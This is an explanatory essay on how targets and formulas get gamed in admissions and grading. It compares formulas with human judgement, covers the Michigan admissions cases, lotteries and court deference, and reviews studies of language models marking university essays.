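Many proxies remain useful when they become targets. *Constructing Goodhart* points out that if a measure equals the goal plus unrelated random error of roughly constant size, choosing the highest score is still the best policy. The winner will usually be good as well as lucky. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if very large errors are common enough, pushing the measure further can become useless or even harmful. Thomas mentions essay-marking software that gave high scores to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. Such an error hardly matters while pupils write ordinary essays, but someone who searches thousands of texts for the highest mark may well find the gibberish.

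A proxy is also safe when the goal can only be reached through it and no way of raising it harms anything else. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story of a Soviet factory that was judged on the number of nails it made and produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails was a good guide to how many machines to install, since extra machines affected nothing else, but a bad guide to the shape of the mould, because a smaller mould made more nails by making each one worse. Similarly, a college that wants students who can swim 400 metres can safely publish a test of swimming 400 metres, because nobody can train for it without becoming a better swimmer. A written test on swimming technique would be much easier to game.

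The effect of a target also depends on the starting point. If a factory makes far too few nails because it is too careful about quality, a target for quantity will help at first. An exam target may improve pupils' knowledge, confidence and study habits at a school that has let them fall behind. The harm begins once the easy improvements have run out and raising the mark means giving up something else. A target can therefore work well for its first few years and then do damage, even if the rule stays the same.

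Changing an input was harder in Texas than in Colombia. A Texan family had to send a child to a different school for years, which few did, while a Colombian official only had to alter some answers on a form. Before publishing their rule, the governors could check how easily an applicant, a parent or a teacher could raise each component without any real improvement. Afterwards, they could use the method that exposed the problem in Colombia, where surveys with nothing at stake provided honest scores for comparison. If applicants' essay marks rise every year but admitted students write no better than earlier intakes in an ungraded exercise in their first week, the college should stop trusting the essays.

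## Explicit formulas, human judgement and where decisions are hidden

If applicants learn to game a college's admissions formula, its governors may want to replace it with experienced staff who read each file and decide. In this approach, which universities call holistic review, readers consider the whole application without fixed weights. This would make it harder for applicants to work out how to game the process, but also harder for outsiders to see how the college chose. Researchers disagree about whether using a formula or a human reader hides more of how decisions are made.

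### The case that a formula exposes judgement

Suppose an application reader chooses Martin over Rosa and cites his higher exam mark. That may be the real reason, or Rosa's address may have put the reader off without the reader noticing. Nobody can rerun that decision with a different address on the file, but anyone with a copy of a formula can change only the address and see whether the score changes.

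Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein built a legal argument on this difference in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). People who discriminate can lie about their reasons, and often don't know them. A firm that trains a model has to choose an outcome to predict, the variables the model may use and the records it learns from, and an investigator can examine each choice. The investigator learns how a complicated model behaves by feeding it cases rather than by reading its code, and this requires laws that make firms keep their data and hand them over. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, add that algorithms require far more specificity than human decisions usually allow.

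The hospital software that predicted cost supports them. Once researchers had the inputs and the target, they could train the model on a different target and count how many more Black patients it would select, which they could not have done with a committee of doctors.

Formulas also tend to predict better than experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl began this line of research in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts' forecasts and simple statistical rules. The experts were clearly more accurate in at most one. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies. Statistical rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of them, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found in 2013 that combining facts about job applicants by formula, instead of by judgement,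 improved predictions of job performance by more than 50%.

Part of the reason is that people apply their own standards unevenly. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who had judged the same 861 psychiatric patients from test results. He worked out the weights each clinician seemed to be using and applied them mechanically. Most clinicians were less accurate than the formula derived from their own judgements. A reader who weighs "the whole person" may similarly be applying an unwritten formula inconsistently.

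Meehl accepted that people should sometimes override a formula. For example, a formula might correctly give someone a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore it. However, experts tend to see such exceptions too often, which is one reason their overrides often make forecasts worse.

All of these studies need an outcome that both sides accept, such as a diagnosis or a supervisor's rating, so they would help the college's governors only if everyone wanted to predict something like first-year marks.

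### The case that a formula hides judgement

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to calculation when outsiders distrust them. "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide," Porter wrote. British actuaries in the 1850s were secure enough to tell Parliament that no fixed formula could replace their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which had to defend its dams against rival agencies, utilities and railways, developed ever more detailed rules for comparing costs and benefits. Somebody still had to decide what counted as a benefit, but disputes about that attract less attention than disputes about whether to build a dam.

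A rejection letter can have the same effect. If a consultant has set *k*, the bonus for beating one's schoolmates, at 0.3, the college can tell Rosa that she scored 90.6 and that Martin, who took the last place, scored 93. She can check the arithmetic, but she can't learn from the letter that someone chose 0.3, or that half the governors would have chosen a number that put her ahead of Martin.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst and colleagues, describes related errors. One is the framing trap, studying a rule without the institution that uses it. Another is the formalism trap, treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a word like "fairness", which people contest and which depends partly on procedure. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky shows why the framing trap matters. When the state introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting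 trial, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. The difference came from how judges responded to the scores, so an auditor who had only the formula would have missed it. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient after seeing the scores, while judges in racially mixed cities changed less. Within any one county, the two groups benefited about equally.

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) quotes the Kentucky study and goes further, arguing that asking whether an algorithm is fair is usually a category error because fairness belongs to the whole system that makes the decision. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, they have never let outsiders audit whether it predicts performance at work. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool found that adding a bookshelf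 to the background raised the candidate's score. Software can treat men and women equally and still fail to predict performance, which a bias audit won't reveal.

Narayanan objects on political grounds that researchers have used technical language as "a back door for values". The public should debate how much a company or a state should do to correct past injustice, but whoever chooses a fairness formula decides this out of public view. That person may be an engineer with no authority to make the decision. Narayanan argues that algorithms for organ allocation have shifted priority towards saving the most life overall and away from other moral considerations, with little public debate.

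Narayanan notes that algorithmic bureaucracies have to make their values explicit, while traditional ones leave them unstated, but argues that people are bad at stating their values in advance. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials can't say in the abstract whether they prefer liberty or security, and that they discover what they value by choosing between concrete policies. When a project requires an objective at the start, it therefore tends to be chosen by whoever is most persistent or happens to be writing the code.

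The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Kleinberg and colleagues describe what an investigator could find with access and time, while Porter and Narayanan describe what usually happens when nobody with authority looks. Even a court that does look may not recognise the value judgement because, as Hu argues in *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference*, disagreements about race can reach the court as technical disputes over method.

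### Michigan's points and Michigan's readers

The University of Michigan used both methods at once, and in June 2003 the Supreme Court ruled on both. Its undergraduate college scored applicants out of 150, and 100 points guaranteed a place. *Gratz v. Bollinger*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints opinions that list many of the points.

| Attribute | Points |
|---|---|
| Grades and test scores | up to 110 |
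| Member of an under-represented minority | 20 |
| Athletic ability | 20 |
| Social or economic disadvantage | 20 |
| Living in Michigan | 10 |
| Leadership and service | up to 5 |
| Artistic talent | up to 5 |

The law school had no such table, and its staff considered race as one factor among many when they read each file. It received more than 3,500 applications a year for about 350 places, according to Oregon State University's *Grutter v. Bollinger*.

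The Court struck down the points by six votes to three and upheld the law school's system by five to four. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the points were automatic. The college checked whether an applicant belonged to a listed group and added 20, whatever else the file contained, and this was decisive for virtually every minimally qualified minority applicant. Someone with the talent of Monet or Picasso could get only five points for it. The college replied that it had too many applications to read each one as the law school did. Rehnquist answered that inconvenience doesn't make an unconstitutional system constitutional. In the law school case, Justice O'Connor accepted diversity as a goal. She wrote that effective participation by every racial and ethnic group in civic life is essential, in a passage reprinted in Education Week's *In the Court's Words* (2003). She distinguished the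 two systems by whether a reader could give an applicant's background more or less weight depending on the rest of the file.

Justice Souter thought this was a difference of form, because any system that favours some applicants for their race gives race some weight, and the college had merely written its weight down. Justice Ginsburg predicted that universities would keep trying to enrol minority students whether or not the law let them be candid about it, and she preferred a fully disclosed programme to one that reached similar numbers through "winks, nods, and disguises". The journalist Stuart Taylor opposed racial preferences, but in *The Affirmative Action Decisions* he read the rulings in much the same way, as a signal that universities should conceal how large their preferences were.

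The evidence in the law school case supports Ginsburg on the size of the effect. An expert for the university estimated that under-represented minorities, who made up 14.5% of the class that entered in 2000, would have made up 4% if the school had ignored race. Race therefore had no nominal weight at the law school but a large effective weight. Rehnquist, who dissented in that case, pointed out that Black applicants were 9.7% of the pool and 9.4% of those admitted in 1995, and 7.5% and 7.3% in 2000. Admissions readers exercising individual judgement had produced figures that might have come from a quota. It took a lawsuit and statisticians on both sides to establish this. For the college, a newspaper reader could see the 20 points and compare them with the 12 given for a perfect SAT score, as President Bush did in a speech that January.

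O'Connor's distinction still has some substance. The points table gave the same 20 points to a surgeon's daughter and to someone whose family had suffered directly from segregation, while someone reading their applications could tell them apart. A longer formula could have made some of those distinctions too, but only the ones its designers had thought of. Michigan's openness was also not entirely voluntary. Before the points table, the college had used grids that set different standards by race, and they became public because Carl Cohen, a philosopher at the university, filed a freedom-of-information request.

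### Secrecy and gaming

A problem with Ginsburg's argument for disclosure is that people can game a rule once they know it. Colombian officials altered families' answers far more once they had the poverty formula, and a college that publishes its weights tells applicants where to spend their money. Keeping the rule secret looks like an easy remedy.

Keeping a rule secret can make an institution's own decisions less accurate. The college that wanted families who originally had at least 100 books set its cut-off at 299, knowing that qualified families would buy the rest. If it keeps that number secret, a family with 150 books doesn't know it has to buy 149 more, and the college rejects someone it wanted. To avoid this, the college would have to lower the cut-off to 100. But then a family with no books that hears the number from a friend on the staff can spend £1,000 and get in. *Strategic Classification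 in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) proves a general version of this result and gives conditions under which it holds.

Secrets also leak unevenly, because a family that can pay a former admissions officer for advice will learn more than Rosa's family. And secrecy protects the college from people with a legitimate reason to examine its decisions. Outsiders could study Harvard's personal rating only because a lawsuit forced the university to release six years of records.

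But applicants and auditors don't need the same information at the same time. A college could tell applicants which qualities it assesses, keep the details of its essay marking private, and give an outside auditor everything, including the files of people it rejected. Kleinberg and colleagues' argument depends only on the auditor having access. This compromise disadvantages applicants, who can't check the auditor's work and may not know what to prepare for. It makes most sense for components that are easy to fake.

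### Drawing lots above a threshold

The college could instead use a lottery. It would set a standard, put everyone who meets it into a draw, and publish the whole procedure. It would no longer have to pretend that it had a reason to prefer Sam to Nadia when their order depended on whether the exam counted for 50% or 55%. The political theorist Peter Stone defends lotteries on this ground in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011). A draw excludes all reasons, including bad ones such as prejudice or a donor's phone call, so it suits cases where no good reasons remain for choosing between candidates.

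How much a lottery lowers the first-year pass rate depends on where the college sets the standard. Suppose 80% of the 100 highest-scoring applicants would pass the first year, along with 70% of the next 50 and 50% of the 100 after that.

| How the college fills 100 places | Expected number who pass |
|---|---|
| Takes the top 100 | 80 |
| Draws from the top 150 | 77 |
| Draws from the top 250 | 66 |

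Losing three passes might be acceptable if it ends arguments about the last decimal place, but losing 14 probably isn't. Gaming would also fall. If clearing the threshold gives a two-in-three chance of a place, a family that values the place at £2,000 will value clearing the threshold at only £1,333. It will therefore spend less on books, and it gains nothing by spending more once it is over the line. Everyone just below the line still has a reason to game.

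Dutch medical schools have the longest experience with admission lotteries. From 1972 they admitted students through a national lottery that gave applicants with better school grades a better chance. In 1996 Meike Vernooy, with an average grade of 9.6 out of 10, lost the draw for the third time, and the outcry led the government to guarantee places to applicants with an average of 8 or more. The government abolished the lottery in 2017, then let universities use one again from 2023, partly out of concern that selection favoured applicants from privileged families. Louise Urlings-Strop and colleagues (2009) compared the two routes at a Rotterdam medical school that used both. Selected students dropped out less than half as often as lottery students, but the two groups got similar grades. Rejected applicants could still enter the lottery, so the lottery group was not a random sample, and the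 comparison may overstate the benefits of selection.

If the governors use a lottery, they still have to make most of their original choices. They need a score to decide who enters the draw, and if that score understates group B's ability, fewer of group B's able applicants will qualify.

### When courts defer

When a rejected applicant or a disappointed student goes to court, how closely the judge will examine the decision depends on what kind of decision it was. In England and Wales, the Higher Education Act 2004 stops the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which hears students' complaints, from considering matters of academic judgement. The courts take a similar approach. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) cites the judicial view that a court's opinion of a student's mark would be "jejune and inappropriate". A student can still complain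 that the university got a fact wrong or followed an unfair procedure.

American courts also defer on grades. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Supreme Court told judges to leave an academic decision alone unless it departed so far from accepted norms that the people responsible could not have exercised professional judgement. The main exception, according to Walsh (2026) in *What Happens When Parents Take Schools to Court Over Their Kids' Grades*, is that courts defer less when a grade takes non-academic factors into account. In 1984, for example, a Pennsylvania court overturned a school's decision to cut a pupil's grades by ten percentage points in every subject because she had drunk a glass of wine on a school trip. The court thought the lower grades misrepresented what she had learned. In effect it was testing their validity, since a grade that includes a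 punishment no longer measures only achievement.

Courts can defer to educators' judgement about goals as well as marks. In 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the University of Michigan Law School's judgement that diversity was essential to its educational mission. In 2023, when it ended race-conscious admissions, it did not defer to Harvard in the same way. Chief Justice Roberts objected that aims such as training future leaders were too vague for a court to tell when a university had achieved them, so the lack of a number, which had helped the law school, counted against Harvard.

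As far as the Kerala rulings show, judges treat formulas in a similar way. The same court rejected a formula that the state had changed after the exam, but accepted nearly the same one when the state gave notice of it. A formula does help a claimant, because it is much easier to show that a university added up wrongly or ignored its published rule than to show that an experienced marker was wrong to give an essay 58.

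### Marking by language models

A language model's marks come from neither an explicit formula nor human judgement. The marking criteria are readable, but nobody can follow the model's steps from an essay to a mark of 58, and no expert has formed an opinion of the essay.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, tested two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, on 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words. One academic had already marked each essay on seven criteria. The researchers chose essays from across the range of marks and gave the models four sets of conditions:

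- the marking criteria alone, with a new chat for each essay;
- the criteria alone, with all the essays in one chat;
- the criteria and some of the human marks;
- the criteria and some of the human marks with the markers' comments.

The models' average marks were close to the human average of 66.1, ranging from 3.6 marks below it to 7.3 above. Marks for individual essays differed more. A model's overall mark could be 24 below the human mark or 21 above it, and on one criterion, organisation, the gap reached 40. The models also bunched their marks in the middle. The researchers estimated that a model would give about 66 to an essay that a human had given 50, and about 67 to one that a human had given 80.

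A second human would also tend to mark the best essays lower, since the highest marks partly reflect some luck, but this can't explain a gap of 30 marks shrinking to one. Stretching the scale wouldn't reliably separate the bunched marks, because a model's overall mark for the same essay typically varied by 1.5 to 2 marks between attempts, more than the gap being stretched. Kay told Times Higher Education (*AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, 2026) that the models failed "even with extensive training", but the researchers only showed the models examples in a chat and did not retrain one on human marks.

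Both models were out of date by the time the study appeared. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a project led by Cambridge psychologists, tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on psychology essays from three universities. The table compares the three models' combined marks with the human marks.

| University | Same degree class as the human marker | Average difference in marks |
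|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 |

Human markers of essays often disagree with one another, and at Cambridge the models agreed with humans about as well as a second human would. They did worse in two other respects. They marked the best essays too low and the weakest too high, as in Kay and colleagues' study but less severely. They also gave somewhat higher marks for longer essays, more complex sentences and a wider vocabulary, features that had almost no connection with the human marks. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* described this as rewarding "style over substance", which is strong wording for effects that OpRaise describes as mostly small. Developers have since released better models, so these figures can help universities decide what to check but don't reliably show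 what the newest models can do.

The models were very consistent. Gemini and Claude gave the identical mark at least 98% of the time when they marked the same 100 essays again on different days. The three models also agreed more with one another than with the human markers. Using one model for every essay removes the luck of getting a harsh marker, but the model's mistakes don't average out. If it overrates long sentences, it does so across the whole university rather than in one marker's pile of essays.

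This gives some support to Kleinberg and colleagues. OpRaise detected the preference for long sentences by analysing hundreds of marks from the same marker, and a university could go further by having the model mark one essay rewritten in ten styles. A human marker would notice that the ten versions were the same essay. A language model is therefore easier to test than a person, although it is harder to read than a points table.

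Wonkhe's article is about who has to answer for a mark. The adjudicator defines academic judgement as a matter on which an academic expert's opinion is essential, so its protection from investigation depends on an expert having formed an opinion. Who or what decided a mark is a question of fact, which the adjudicator can investigate. In one case the adjudicator published, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the adjudicator believed the marker's account over a detection tool's result. A marker who had started from a model's draft would have a weaker account.

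Universities usually reply that an academic will check every mark. Wonkhe cites a warning in a working paper from Ofqual, England's exam regulator, that people who see a suggested mark tend to anchor on it. It also describes an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers were given a piece of work with a deliberately wrong mark of five out of ten, and told that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI left it 22% further from the correct mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too generous, the label made no difference. Having the academic mark first, without seeing the model's mark, avoids the anchoring but loses most of the time saving.

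This is a forecast about how the adjudicator and the courts will rule. Universities could reply that machines have scored multiple-choice tests for decades, and nobody thinks academics gave up their judgement by using them, since academics wrote the questions and decided which answers were right. But a student can prove that a scanner misread a multiple-choice answer, so if marking an essay by model is the same sort of process, students should be able to challenge its errors too. Losing deference would hurt universities, but it would let students challenge a decision that the law currently shields.

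### Making the choices in public

A formula shows what somebody decided, but not why they decided it, who objected or what the alternatives were. The simplest proposal is to publish that information too. The college's record might include these entries.

| Choice | Decision | Reason | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Passing the first year | The records are complete | It ignores what applicants have already overcome |
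| Bonus for beating schoolmates | *k* = 0.6 | Most governors want to reward progress from a worse start | Past students' marks support *k* = −0.2 |
| Weight of the exam | 55% | Essay markers often disagree | At 50%, some places would go to different people |

The second row matters most to Martin, who misses a place by 1.2 marks. If he saw only the formula, he could think that statistics had shown Rosa to be the better prospect. With the record, he can see that the governors deliberately overrode the statistics, and he can dispute their decision.

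Governments have tried compulsory disclosure, with discouraging results. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. British government departments have had to publish records of their algorithms since 2024, but a parliamentary committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. These figures don't show whether published records improve decisions.

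The philosopher Anna Alexandrova wants the people affected to help make the choices. She argues in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018) that many measures rest on "mixed claims", which look factual but contain a value judgement. "Commuting lowers well-being" is one, because it depends on what counts as well-being. "Applicants from this school are less deserving" would be another. Alexandrova doesn't conclude that such claims are mere opinion, because researchers can bring the value judgement into the open, check whether it is controversial, and settle it with the people who have a stake in it. She and Mark Fabian tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, where academics, staff and people who had lived in financial hardship worked out together what it means to thrive when money is short. The project showed that such a group can agree on an account, but it had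 no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the charity's clients were better off as a result.

*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, provides firmer evidence from a food charity in Pittsburgh. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff repeatedly chose which of two organisations should receive a delivery. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices and counted the models' outputs as votes on every donation. When the researchers replayed past donations, this method sent more food to poorer areas than staff had, without making volunteers drive farther. It also fits Lindblom's view of how people discover their values, since nobody had to say in the abstract how much poverty mattered compared with distance.

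Participants in Pittsburgh were sharing out donations and mostly wanted the same thing, whereas college applicants are rivals, and a parent on the panel may favour weights that suit their own child. Consultation on general principles can also leave people unprepared for the results. In 2020 Ofqual consulted the public on the statistical model that would award grades in place of England's cancelled exams, and received more than 12,000 responses. Yet the government abandoned the model's grades for A-levels, the exams pupils take at the end of school, four days after pupils received them. The college could reduce both problems by recruiting people with no child applying and showing them the anonymised lists that rival rules would have produced from an earlier year's applicants. It could then ask them which rule is fairer.
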